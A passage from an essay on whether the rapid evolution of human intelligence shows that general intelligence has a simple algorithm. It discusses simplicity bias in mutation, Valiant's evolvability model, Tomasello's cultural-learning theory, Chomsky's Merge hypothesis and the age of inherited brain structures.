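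For RNA, a molecule related to DNA that folds into various shapes, the team measured complexity by how far a computer could compress a written description of the folds. Strands 30 letters long have about three million possible folding patterns, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple. The patterns common in nature tended to be those that random sequences often produced. The last test used a model of cell division in yeast, with 60 equations and 156 adjustable numbers. When the researchers varied these numbers at random, the level of one key molecule usually rose and fell in a simple pattern. The pattern of real yeast was both the simplest and the most common.

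Johnston and colleagues cite some evidence on a larger scale, from research on teeth in which mutations more often led to simpler shapes than to more complex ones. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias towards simplicity in biomorphs, branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins invented as a toy model of how bodies grow. It adds that clear evidence from real development will be harder to get. A bias of this kind could also speed evolution up. In the simulations in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil, 2018), populations reached their targets sooner when mutations favoured simple patterns. The researchers built the bias into the mutations, so their result is about the effect it would have if it existed.

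If one simple and one complex design would both produce general intelligence, these findings are a reason to expect evolution to reach the simple one first. If the neocortex repeats one circuit throughout, as Hawkins thinks, it is the kind of structure the theory predicts. But Johnston and colleagues say their arguments may fail for complex traits that many places in the genome affect, such as brain size and test scores. Variation in these traits is plentiful and may run about equally in all directions, which would leave little bias toward simple designs. The bias also matters most when something new first appears and over long periods, whereas the human lineage is short.

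The bias favours simple forms in general, most of which can't think. In the simulation, every 16-tile shape was as good as any other, but an arrangement of neurons isn't useful to an animal just because it is simple. Perhaps no simple arrangement produces general intelligence. The bias would then have delayed the evolution of intelligence by repeatedly producing simple brains that fell short of it.

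A regular form can also have a cause outside the genes. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that the best solution to a problem is often simple when the constraints are simple, and that many physical constraints are simple. This may help explain the shapes of shells and eyeballs. It is less likely to apply to a brain that has to deal with predators, weather and the plans of its neighbours.

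### The eye and the wheel

The eye is the standard example of a complicated organ that could evolve quickly. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, traced a route from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells to an eye with a focusing lens, like a fish's. The patch sinks into a cup, the cup's opening narrows, and a lens forms in it. Each small change lets the animal see slightly more detail. According to *The Evolution of Complex Organs*, the model allows some length, width or protein density to change by only 0.005 per cent per generation.

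Such tiny changes compound, and the whole route takes about 364,000 generations. By then they amount to stretching a single length about 80 million times:

1.00005^364,000 ≈ 80,000,000

On this estimate, which deliberately assumes a slow rate of evolution, small animals that breed once a year could evolve an eye in less than half a million years. The human line has had about 260,000 generations, which would be enough to evolve most of an eye.

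*Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a later check that gave the estimate preliminary support, but notes that modeling only the eye's geometry may be a limitation. The calculation starts with light-detecting cells already in place and leaves out the nerve circuits that use a sharper image. The shape alone, a ball with a lens in front, may have quite a short description, so Nilsson and Pelger's result is weaker evidence that evolution finds complex designs quickly than it first appears. It is better evidence for why a search can be quick, which is that every intermediate eye is slightly more useful than the one before.

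The wheel, by contrast, is so simple that a child can make one from a cardboard disc and a pencil, but no animal travels on wheels. The zoologist Michael LaBarbera wrote in 1983 that every biologist knows the question of why they don't (quoted in Improbable Research's *Again, Why Don't Animals Have Wheels?*, 2013). Nearly all the freely rotating parts in nature are microscopic. Many bacteria swim by turning a corkscrew-shaped tail with a rotary motor, and cells store energy with the help of a spinning enzyme. The largest freely rotating part seems to be a rod in the gut of some clams and snails that helps them digest food.

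One explanation for why animals don't have wheels is that the intermediate stages would be useless. A wheel that turns only part of the way isn't much help to an animal, and living tissue needs blood vessels and nerves, which would twist and tear if it kept turning. LaBarbera, as Science Musings (1993) reports, thinks instead that wheels and propellers are not necessarily the best way to get around. Legs cope better with mud and rocks, and fins and wings work well in water and air. If he is right, animals never had much to gain from wheels, and we can learn little from the absence of wheels about what evolution can find.

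A wheel may also be simple only for people with saws and drills. An embryo's parts have to grow while joined together, and the instructions for growing a part that ends up detached might be long. The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, and genetic programs run on the machinery of a developing embryo. Even if evolution does find short genetic programs first, they may not be short in Python, and evolution may be unable to find some programs that are.

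### What makes a search fast or slow

Biologists picture these differences as a fitness landscape, in which the height of each possible design represents its reproductive success. Selection moves a population uphill in small steps. The route to the eye is a long, gentle slope. If the intermediate stages of a wheel are useless, the wheel is on a peak beyond a valley of less successful designs.

A combination lock with ten dials has ten billion possible codes, and a thief who tries them at random will usually need years to open it. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, he can find a code of the same length in at most 100 tries.

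Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, gives a mathematical version of this contrast. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant imagines an organism with n sensors, each either on or off, which must decide whether to respond, for instance by making a protein. For every combination of sensor readings, x, there is a best response. He measures the performance of the organism's actual circuit as:

Perf = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

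Here f(x) is the best response and r(x) the actual one, each written as +1 or −1, and D(x) is how often that combination occurs. The total is 1 for a circuit that is always right and 0 for one that does no better than tossing a coin. Valiant calls a class of responses evolvable if mutation and selection can reliably bring the total as close to 1 as one likes, from any starting circuit, with a reasonable population size and number of generations. Both may grow like n² or some other fixed power of n, but they may not double with every extra sensor.

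Some organisms do best if they respond only when every sensor in a certain group is on, such as sensors 1 and 4. A mutation can add a sensor to the circuit, remove one, or swap one for another, so an organism with n sensors has only about n² possible mutations. Valiant proves that such rules are evolvable when all combinations of sensor readings are equally common. Adding a missing sensor improves performance even before the circuit is complete.

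Now suppose the organism should respond when an *odd number* of the sensors in the group are on. A circuit that uses all but one of these sensors is right exactly half the time, because the missing sensor is on half the time and reverses the correct answer whenever it is. The circuit's performance is 0, the same as that of a circuit with entirely the wrong sensors, so selection can't favor circuits that are nearly right. With 100 sensors there are about 10³⁰ possible groups, and Valiant shows that no arrangement of mutations makes such rules evolvable in his sense.

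The two kinds of rule have almost the same algorithmic complexity, since each consists of a short general instruction and a list of the sensors that count, which takes at most n bits. Yet one evolves easily and the other practically never does. In this case, at least, we could infer something about the shape of the fitness landscape from how quickly evolution found a rule, but hardly anything about the rule's length.

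A person who could look at individual cases, instead of just the overall score, could find the right group in an odd-number rule with some algebra. Valiant points out that other learning methods handle these rules well, so evolution can find only part of what can be learned. His proofs cover one idealised model, and he leaves open whether real evolution is more powerful. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) tested the model in simulations of six kinds of rule and said it had been largely untested until then.

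On a flat landscape, the length of a target strongly affects how long evolution takes to find it. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, studied how long a population takes to find a stretch of DNA with a new function when nothing short of that function is useful. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence matches the target at about a quarter of its positions, and without selection, mutations pull any sequence back towards that level. Unless such a poor match is already good enough, the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Searching with many populations at once doesn't solve the problem, and sexual reproduction shortens the search too little to matter. On such a landscape, a fast discovery would be strong evidence that the target was short.

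Chatterjee and colleagues then argue that evolution can find long sequences by repeatedly starting close to them. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, and the spare copy may be only a few mutations away from a new function. Most copies pick up other mutations and never gain that function. But if the genome keeps producing such copies, one will probably succeed in a reasonable time, even if the gene is long, because most of the sequence was right to begin with. The model assumes reproduction by cloning and mutations that spread one at a time, so it applies better to a new gene than to the gradual evolution of a larger brain.

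Valiant reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Once an organism has a useful circuit, that circuit's output can serve as an extra sensor for the next one. Such layers can build up to any degree of complexity, as long as each is useful when it appears. The latest layer may evolve quickly however many layers are beneath it.

Both theories assume the target exists before the search begins. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* objects that evolution also creates new possibilities as it goes. For instance, animals have genomes about twice as large as those of their ancestors, with new types of circuit for controlling genes. A theorem about searching a fixed set of designs can be only a partial guide to such a change.

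Nobody has mapped the fitness landscape between our ape ancestors and modern humans. If fitness rose steadily along the way, the speed of the change suggests only that the path was not very long. If most changes along the way brought no advantage, our ancestors were probably either very close to human intelligence already or lucky.

### When a trait begins to pay

Even a change that is easy to make will not spread by selection until its benefits outweigh its disadvantages. A large brain uses a lot of energy. It also matures slowly, so a child depends on others for years and may die before having children. For most animals, these disadvantages may outweigh any benefit of more thinking.

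The history of mammals shows why a sudden rise can be misleading evidence of a simple design. Mammals first appeared about 225 million years ago, but for more than 150 million years no known mammal was much bigger than a badger. Within about ten million years of the large dinosaurs dying out 66 million years ago, some mammals weighed hundreds of kilograms. Mammals grew because the animals that had kept them small were gone, and nobody infers from their rapid growth that the design of a large mammal is especially simple.

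Palaeontologists call a delay between the origin of a group and its success a macroevolutionary lag. *Approaches to Macroevolution* mentions warm-bloodedness, which should have helped animals succeed at once but, judging by the fossils, took a long time to do so. But sudden success is also common among complicated innovations. *Puzzles in modern biology. II* begins by describing several major changes as abrupt, including the new body forms of the Cambrian explosion and human language. If complex things often arise abruptly, then P(fast | complex) is not small.

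Something similar may have happened in the human line. A drier climate replaced some African forest with grassland, and stone tools gave our ancestors better access to meat and marrow. Either change could have made a larger brain a net advantage. The genes that enlarge the cortex appeared early, which would fit a delay of this kind. Researchers still disagree about whether any change in conditions mattered and, if so, which mattered most.

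Animals had brains for about half a billion years before humans appeared. If evolution tends to find simple designs sooner, this delay is evidence against general intelligence being simple, and the calculation has to include it too. Suppose a simple form of general intelligence had a 10% chance of remaining undiscovered for that long, and a complex form had a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio for the delay is then 0.1 / 0.5, or one fifth, which cancels the factor of 5 in the earlier example.

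A believer in a simple algorithm could reply that general intelligence was always easy for evolution to find, but its benefits rarely outweighed its drawbacks. This reasonably explains the delay, but it weakens the inference from fast evolution to a simple design. If intelligence became useful only under certain conditions, we should expect little change before those conditions arose and rapid change afterwards, whether or not the design was simple. The speed is still some evidence, because even under ideal conditions a large set of interlocking new parts would take longer to evolve than a small adjustment. It favours the view that the human addition was small, which the comparison of genomes already supports.

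### Why the brain's complexity is weak evidence too

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency are "almost zero evidence" that powerful AI will be hard to build. He is responding to sceptics, who often argue in the other direction, from the intricacy of the brain to the difficulty of building a mind. Evolution typically makes things complicated, he says, even where a simple design would serve human purposes nearly as well or better. Our brains would look just as they do even if a plain artificial network ten times the size of a brain were enough for powerful AI, so the likelihood ratio here is also close to 1.

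Several of Kokotajlo's reasons concern constraints that engineers can avoid. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, hinder movement and make birth even harder, so selection should favour clever ways of getting more from a small brain. Learning for ten times as long would lengthen childhood and give an animal more chances to die, so it does better to inherit some behaviour as instinct. Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so many small refinements can accumulate without extra testing. Kokotajlo also suggests that much of the brain's complexity may serve to make animals want what helps them reproduce, and may contribute little to their ability to think.

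Kokotajlo's main example is flight. Birds flap, soar on rising air and adjust their feathers from moment to moment, and people built aeroplanes while much of this was still a mystery. He had an assistant collect figures on old engines, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines could deliver as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles. With a strong enough engine, a crude design could fly. He considers this weak evidence about AI and would like to see more cases in which engineers tried to copy something from nature.

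Kokotajlo gives no data on the drawbacks of large brains, but his general point is sound. It is also compatible with the work of Johnston and colleagues, because random mutation can favour simple forms when a trait first appears, while millions of years of refinement under tight limits on energy and size make it more elaborate. However, his argument does not show that a simple design for a mind exists. An aeroplane can't land on a branch, feed itself or raise young, so it does only some of what a bird does, and general intelligence may require a larger share of the brain's functions than flight requires of a bird's.

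His point about free refinements also seems to conflict with the claim in step 2 that selection had little time to add anything during human evolution. Both can be true if most of the refinement happened in the hundreds of millions of years before the human line began. But then the speed of the last few million years doesn't show how much of that older machinery an engineer could leave out.

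## Could one small change, such as language or social learning, explain the difference?

If evolution added only a little to the ape mind, the addition had enormous effects. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks it was a new way of learning from other people, and the linguist Noam Chomsky thinks it was a single operation for combining words. Both base their case partly on how little time evolution had. The strictest versions of their theories, in which Tomasello proposes a single adaptation and Chomsky a single mutation, now look doubtful. But Tomasello may well be right that culture explains much of the difference between people and apes. That would make it easier to believe that the genetic change was small, and harder to believe that human abilities have a short description.

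### Tomasello's argument from time

People have languages, mathematics, governments and machines, and chimpanzees have none of them. In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), Tomasello argued that six million years was too short for natural selection to produce the mental skills behind these one by one. He thought the period was probably even shorter, since most signs of distinctively human thinking are less than two million years old.

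The only process Tomasello knew of that works fast enough is cultural. Someone sharpens a stick to make a spear, someone later adds a stone point, and a third person finds a glue that holds the point on. Each generation learns the improved version and starts from there. This is called cumulative culture, and Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, which turns forwards but doesn't slip back. On his account, natural selection had to supply only the ability that starts the process, which he took to be the understanding that other people have intentions like one's own. That understanding lets a child copy what someone is trying to do.

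The linguist Derek Bickerton reasoned similarly. According to *How Language and Human Altruism Evolved Hand in Hand*, he thought it remarkable enough that even one trait unique to humans had evolved in six million years, so he wanted a single explanation for both language and people's unusual willingness to help strangers.

These arguments rule out a separate evolved mechanism for every human skill, which few people believe in anyway, but they don't show that there was only one change. By the earlier calculation, about 300 mutations with a 3 per cent advantage could have spread one after another on the human line, and many more if they spread at the same time. Even if most of these had nothing to do with the mind, dozens could have changed how people learn, remember and cooperate.

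### Testing children and apes

Tomasello's theory can at least be tested against a rival by comparing young children with apes. If people are born mainly with better social skills and get the rest from their culture, as Tomasello holds, children too young for school should do better than apes only in social tasks. If people are born with more general intelligence than apes, these children should do better at everything.

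Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared 105 children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. In the physical tasks, the children and apes had to track food under moving cups, pick the larger of two amounts, or reach a reward with a stick. In the social tasks, they had to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze, or work out which container a person was trying to open.

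The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. In the social trials, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes 33 to 36 per cent. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes one task in which the children opened a tube with a reward inside the way the experimenter had, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

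Tomasello's theory predicts this pattern, but there are other explanations. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental development ahead of them, so a large inborn advantage in general intelligence might not have appeared yet. In 2008 Frans de Waal and colleagues also objected that the children dealt with an adult of their own species, while the apes dealt with a human.

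Third, the tests may miss real differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. The monkeys did about as well as the apes. Chimpanzees beat macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use, and at none of the social ones. Yet the monkey and ape lines separated at least 24 million years ago, and a chimpanzee's brain is several times as large as a macaque's. If the tests barely detect the effects of this difference in brain size, equal scores for toddlers and chimpanzees are weak evidence that their physical understanding is equal. Even ravens scored about as well as great apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Schmitt and colleagues add that the tasks were originally meant to reveal human skills, so they may underestimate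 other primates.

Later experiments have narrowed the social gap. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes studies in which chimpanzees watched someone who held a false belief about where an object was. The chimpanzees looked towards where that person would search, even though they knew the object had gone. In a 2025 experiment by Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye, three bonobos pointed to a hidden treat sooner and more often when their human partner hadn't seen where it was. These bonobos had lived closely with people, so wild ones might not do the same, but the result shows that apes can adjust their communication to what someone else knows.

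Apes can also learn from each other what none of them would discover alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts after a sequence of three actions. In three months, none opened it. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to open it over the next three months.

Children still do better than chimpanzees when both have to improve on a solution they already have. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues reported an experiment using a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of eight groups of nursery-school children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children showed each other what to do and sometimes gave away their rewards, but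 the chimpanzees did neither. The children were three and four years old, so they already had language and had spent years learning from adults, and we can't tell from this experiment how much of their advantage was inborn.

### How Tomasello's theory changed

In the 1990s Tomasello thought people accumulated culture because they copied techniques, while apes copied only results. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (2022), O'Madagain and Tomasello accept that chimpanzees also learn techniques from one another, such as ways of cracking nuts, without accumulating improvements. So imitation alone can't explain why human culture accumulates.

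One suggestion is that ape culture stops improving once a group has a method that works. Chimpanzees are quick to learn from others when they have no solution of their own, but in one experiment they kept a method that worked even after seeing three others use a more rewarding one. If every member of a group behaves like this, the first workable technique spreads and later improvements don't. Teaching can help improvements spread, because an expert who wants a good hunting partner will press a novice to change methods.

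O'Madagain and Tomasello date this kind of teaching to between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began to make stone tools that are hard to learn to make by watching. Language and shared rules came later, and let a teacher explain that a method works for all flatfish instead of demonstrating it on one fish after another. Later still, people began to give each other reasons for doing things one way rather than another. These changes were spread over several hundred thousand years. Some may have been cultural rather than genetic, but Tomasello no longer explains the whole difference with one adaptation.

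### Clever individuals or accumulated knowledge?

Researchers also disagree about whether human intelligence led to our culture or resulted from it. *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture* (Stout and Hecht, 2017) compares the two views. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that human culture is richer mainly because individuals evolved to be more intelligent, so they invent more and can master harder skills. The other view is that accurate social learning was the crucial change, and much of our intelligence followed from it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), attributing our success to the knowledge that large, well-connected groups accumulate.

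Both sides have to explain why only one species evolved human-like intelligence. Pinker argues that our ancestors had an unusual combination of traits that made the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped to found the study of cultural evolution, point to a problem with how accurate copying first evolved. Brain tissue that makes an animal better at copying uses energy, but the animal gains little if the others know nothing it couldn't work out for itself. They suggest that the ability to copy accurately began as a side effect of something else, such as predicting what rivals will do. Stout and Hecht reply that predicting rivals should benefit many animals, so this still doesn't explain why humans are the only such species.

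In 2018, Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues published a mathematical model of how brains and culture might grow together. Simulated individuals have brains of different sizes and learn either by themselves or from others. A larger brain can hold more useful knowledge but takes more energy to maintain, and knowledge improves the chance of survival. Under most conditions, brain size and knowledge settle at a modest level. But each can drive the other upwards if copying is accurate, knowledge brings large rewards, and the ancestors were already fairly good at learning alone. More knowledge makes a larger brain worthwhile, and larger brains hold more knowledge for the next generation to copy.

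The model shows how a small change in conditions could start a long period of brain growth, and why this would be rare. It can't show that culture caused that growth in our lineage, because it assumes that brains limit how much useful knowledge an individual can hold. Simulated brains reached human size in González-Forero's model, which doesn't explicitly include culture.

Orangutans provide some evidence that social learning and individual intelligence evolve together. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have had more chances to learn from each other. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested both species in zoos with similar surroundings and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The Sumatrans were also more cautious and less rough with objects, which could explain part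 of the result. The study compared only two species, and sociability is just one of several differences between them that might matter.

Toolmaking is another reason to doubt a sharp division between social and individual learning. To make a stone tool, a person has to strike flakes off a core at exactly the right place and angle, and one bad blow can ruin it. Stout's group trained volunteers for 22 months, during which they practised for an average of 167 hours. The volunteers came to understand the method much better, but their control over the blows hardly improved. Watching an expert helps, but each learner has to rediscover the right movements through practice. Skills like this pass between generations only if people learn well both from others and by themselves.

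The brain circuits involved also differ by degrees. One bundle of fibres connects regions that track movement with regions that plan actions. In humans it extends further into the right side of the prefrontal cortex than in chimpanzees, and in macaques it doesn't reach that far. Stout and Hecht say this extension helps people connect the details of a movement with the purpose of a whole sequence. But toolmaking practice changes the same bundle in adults, so learning may account for part of what looks like an inherited difference between species.

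The ability to reason about other minds may be partly learned too. Stout and Hecht discuss a proposal by Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith that children learn to think explicitly about beliefs and knowledge from adults who talk about them, much as they learn to read. Children do learn such concepts sooner if their parents talk more about thoughts and feelings. If Heyes and Frith are right, some of the social skills that Tomasello thought culture needed are products of culture, and genetic change contributed even less to the difference.

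Stout and Hecht reject the idea of a single key event. The oldest stone tools are hundreds of thousands of years older than the first signs of brain growth, and for a long time toolmaking was patchy and showed no progress. It became common only after about 2 million years ago, when brains were growing. Harder methods followed around 1.7 million years ago and again around 700,000 years ago, close to the start of Gingerich's second period of brain growth. This looks more like a process that started and stalled several times than one lucky change.

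### Merge

Chomsky's theory is about a much shorter period. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick, 2014) argues that the central part of human grammar is one operation, called Merge, which combines two items into a set. From "the" and "apples" it makes {the, apples}. Because Merge can use its own results, it can then make {ate, {the, apples}}, and so on without limit.

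Merge can also reuse something already inside a phrase. From {boys, {eat, what}} and "what", it makes {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. We pronounce only the first "what", as in "Guess what boys eat", but we also understand it as the thing eaten. Linguists used to need a separate rule for this kind of movement, but in Chomsky's theory Merge already produces it.

Bolhuis and colleagues infer the date of language from signs of symbolic thinking, such as shell beads about 100,000 years old and engraved plaques from a South African cave about 80,000 years old. All human populations learn languages equally well, so the ability must also be older than their separation. Bolhuis and colleagues conclude that Merge appeared suddenly, some time after *Homo sapiens* did, and that there was not enough time for evolution to make large changes. They think earlier species already had most of what language needs,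 such as hearing and the ability to tell a *b* from a *p*, but lacked the basic concepts that words stand for, Merge, and a way to turn Merge's results into speech or signs. They allow that some of these concepts may be older than Merge, but call this entirely speculative.

Of all the arguments from speed, this one comes closest to inferring a short algorithm directly, since a rule for putting two things into a set is about as short as a rule can be. But the inference can also run the other way, from a simple operation to a late date. A reviewer of Berwick and Chomsky's 2016 book *Why Only Us* suggests in *Inference* that the late date protects the theory, because a neat and perfect operation is more believable if natural selection had no time to modify it. Bolhuis and colleagues themselves call the theory far from established.

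The dates are also uncertain. Chomsky has acknowledged how "thin the empirical record is", according to MIT News. Beads are evidence that people had symbols by a certain time, but people could have talked for 100,000 years without making anything that lasted. In 2025 Tattersall, Shigeru Miyagawa and others proposed an earlier date. They used genetic studies to estimate that human populations began to separate about 135,000 years ago, and concluded that the capacity for language must be at least that old. If Neanderthals also had language, as some researchers think, it probably evolved more than half a million years ago, and the argument from a short window would fail.

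### Was it one mutation?

Berwick and Chomsky argued that the time window was too short for more than one important mutation to arise and spread. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020), de Boer, Thompson and colleagues accepted Berwick and Chomsky's window and population size for the sake of argument, and calculated whether one large step was more likely than several smaller ones. They multiplied the probability that a mutation arises by the probability that it then spreads.

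For a mutation that starts as a single copy, their formula for the chance of spreading to everyone is very nearly:

P(spreads) = 1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s))

If Merge doubled the number of children people had, s would be 1 and the chance would be 49 per cent. A mutation with a 10 per cent advantage would have a chance of about 9 per cent, so at this stage the single large mutation looks better.

But large advantages are extremely rare. Theory and some experiments suggest that the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which each extra bit of benefit makes a mutation rarer by the same factor. De Boer's team set the average benefit at 1/30, so that:

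P(benefit greater than s) = e^(−30s)

About one helpful mutation in 20 then has an advantage of more than 10 per cent, but only one in ten trillion has an advantage of more than 100 per cent. A mutation with a larger advantage is more likely to spread, but this makes up for only a tiny part of its rarity.

The team then simulated populations that gained small and large improvements until the total reached 1. This took a moderate number of steps, usually including at least one that added between 0.1 and 0.4. Under the team's assumptions, a successful step adds about 0.065 on average, so reaching 1 takes roughly 16 steps. Section 4's formula gives a spreading time of about 225 generations per step in a population of 1,500. Even if the steps spread one after another, all 16 would take only about 90,000 years, though waiting for the right mutations would add to this.

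The average benefit of 1/30 comes from a small set of experiments on viruses, and humans may be different. But De Boer and colleagues chose a value that favours mutations with large benefits, and even an average of 1/10 would leave only one helpful mutation in 22,000 with an advantage above 100 per cent. Chomsky's position would be easier to defend without the huge advantage. A single Merge mutation with an initial advantage of 10 per cent would not be especially unlikely on this model, and it could still spread within a few thousand years. The calculation therefore counts more against a single enormous improvement than against a single mutation. It does show, however, that the short window gives us no reason to prefer one mutation to a dozen.

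### Can there be half a Merge?

Berwick and Chomsky had a second argument, which doesn't depend on dates. Either a mind can combine its own combinations without limit or it can't, and no series of small steps leads from a finite number of sentences to an infinite number. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, call this the "no half-Merge" fallacy. (Cedric Boeckx also worked on de Boer's calculation, so the two criticisms are not independent.)

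Martins and Boeckx use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Merge is simple only as a description of what is computed. The neural circuits that carry it out could be intricate and depend on many genes, just as a calculator needs a complicated chip to do addition. Martins and Boeckx know of no new behaviour in any species that arose from a single mutation. They also point out that the same reasoning would imply that a single mutation produced walking on two legs, since a halfway form of it is hard to imagine.

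They also propose that Merge itself could have evolved in at least two steps. It would first have combined separate items, as in {the, book}, and later reused parts of an existing phrase, as in "Guess what boys eat". They argue that reusing parts requires more memory, because it can produce sentences in which the links between words cross. In a Swiss German sentence meaning "we helped Hans paint the house", for instance, the order of the verbs makes these links cross.

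Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reply that the two steps are not simpler than Merge. Each is Merge with an added condition, either that the two items are separate or that one is inside the other, so evolving both before Merge would take more steps than evolving Merge directly. They also argue that the comparison of memory requirements comes from a theory about ordered strings of words, whereas Merge forms unordered sets. They add that everyday questions such as "Where are you going?" already need the supposedly later step, and that combining separate items may be the harder task because it involves searching the speaker's whole vocabulary.

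This reply answers the two-step proposal well, but not the general objection. Berwick and Chomsky agree that the simplicity of an operation doesn't determine how many evolutionary steps it took, and they say they never claimed otherwise. They also agree that language evolved through many steps before Merge. They still claim that forming a set of two items has no simpler parts. Even if that is true, the circuits that made it possible could have evolved gradually for other purposes.

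Other critics divide Merge differently. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* treats joining items in pairs, repeating the operation without limit, and moving phrases as separate properties that need not have evolved together. A creature that could combine two calls, but couldn't combine the results again, would be a plausible intermediate stage. Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported in 2025 that wild bonobos combine calls in pairs, and that in some pairs one call modifies the meaning of the other. Other researchers claimed in 2022 that Japanese tits have a basic form of Merge, but Beckers, Huybregts and colleagues replied in *No evidence for language syntax in songbird vocalizations* (2024) that the birds might just be responding differently to different sequences of calls. Marc Hauser, who has worked with Chomsky and shares some of his ideas, doubts that anyone can test the theory, because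 other animals' abilities are too limited and the fossil record contains too little evidence about language.

*The origins of language in teaching* (Laland, 2016) gives a more gradual account that links language to culture. Even a few words, such as "dig here" or "not that one", would have helped a parent teach a child, and parents have little reason to mislead their own children. Better language made teaching easier and more accurate, more teaching produced more knowledge, and more knowledge gave people more to talk about. Laland argues that this happened only in humans because only humans taught each other enough for language to be worth the effort. He cites an experiment in which people learned stone toolmaking better when someone taught them, especially with words, while watching alone didn't help. His account is also hard to test, but it doesn't need a single large step.

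### How much is left to learn

Suppose Chomsky is right that the human addition was Merge. Programmers have been able to build nested lists since the 1950s, but this did not enable computers to talk. Merge is useful only to a mind that already has concepts to combine and some reason to combine them. Bolhuis and colleagues likewise list words and their meanings as another requirement for language. If evolution added only Merge, that would strongly support step 3, but nearly everything that step 4 is about would be in the parts that were already there.

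Words also have to be learned. In 2019 Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi roughly estimated that an adult speaker of English has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, or 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all of it concerns the meanings of words. Grammar accounts for only about 700 bits, which fits Chomsky's view that grammar is simple. This estimate is about ten times the total from the earlier, equally rough count of useful genetic changes on the human line. It covers only one language and leaves out the knowledge people pass on through language.

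If human abilities come mostly from culture, the genetic change behind them could have been small and the abilities still complex. Much of what a doctor or a farmer can do depends on knowledge that no single person could have discovered. People built up that knowledge over thousands of generations by trying things and copying what worked, so the speed of genetic evolution doesn't measure how much design this process produced.

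Someone who believes the algorithm is simple can reply that people created this culture. A short learning program, run in billions of bodies on a planet like ours, might create something similar, so culture needn't add to the program's length. That is correct, but more than 100 billion people have lived, and it took them some 300,000 years to get from stone tools to chemistry. An engineer who didn't want to wait that long would have to give the program what people already know, for instance by training it on their writing. The algorithm might still be short, but on its own it could no more do chemistry than the first *Homo sapiens* could.

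## How much of the design was in place before the human line began?

Nearly all of the design was in place before the human line began. Humans inherited their neurons, their basic ways of learning and every major part of their brains from animals that lived long before the first apes. A small difference between apes and humans therefore limits only the size of what evolution added last, which, like the two hundred lines added to the word processor in section 1, changed a much larger program. The size of the human genome puts a rough limit of about 750 megabytes on the whole inherited design, and the useful part is probably less than a tenth of that. This is far too little to list the brain's connections one by one, but it is enough for a very large program.

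### The age of the parts

| What humans inherited | What it does | Rough age (years) | Animals that share it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons and synapses | Carry signals and pass them from cell to cell | 600 million | Nearly all animals, including jellyfish |
| Learning from reward | Makes an animal repeat actions that turned out well | more than 500 million | Vertebrates, and many others such as insects |
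| Basal ganglia | Help choose between possible actions | more than 500 million | All vertebrates |
| Cerebellum | Helps coordinate movement | 450 million | All vertebrates with jaws |
| Neocortex | Perception, planning and, in humans, language | 200 million | All mammals, including the platypus |

Most of these ages come from comparing living animals. Lampreys, for example, are jawless fish whose line separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. In 2011 Marcus Stephenson-Jones, Sten Grillner and colleagues reported that a lamprey's basal ganglia have the same main parts as a mammal's, with similar connections, so the common ancestor probably had them too. This method can mislead if a trait evolved twice, as reward learning may have in insects and vertebrates. Some ingredients are older than the ages in the table. Sponges have no neurons, but they have genes for many of the proteins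 found in synapses.

Even the neocortex, the youngest structure in the table, is about 30 times as old as the human line. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador says its basic organisation was in place when placental mammals arose about 100 million years ago. He knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle that a mouse's brain lacks. Language and reason appeared so recently, he argues, that they may be fairly easy to achieve once the neural foundation is solid. Brooks takes a similar position, with the same condition. Zador also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on a billion years of experience in sensing and moving.

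An old part need not be a complicated one. Reward learning seems to depend on a rule that fits on one line:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

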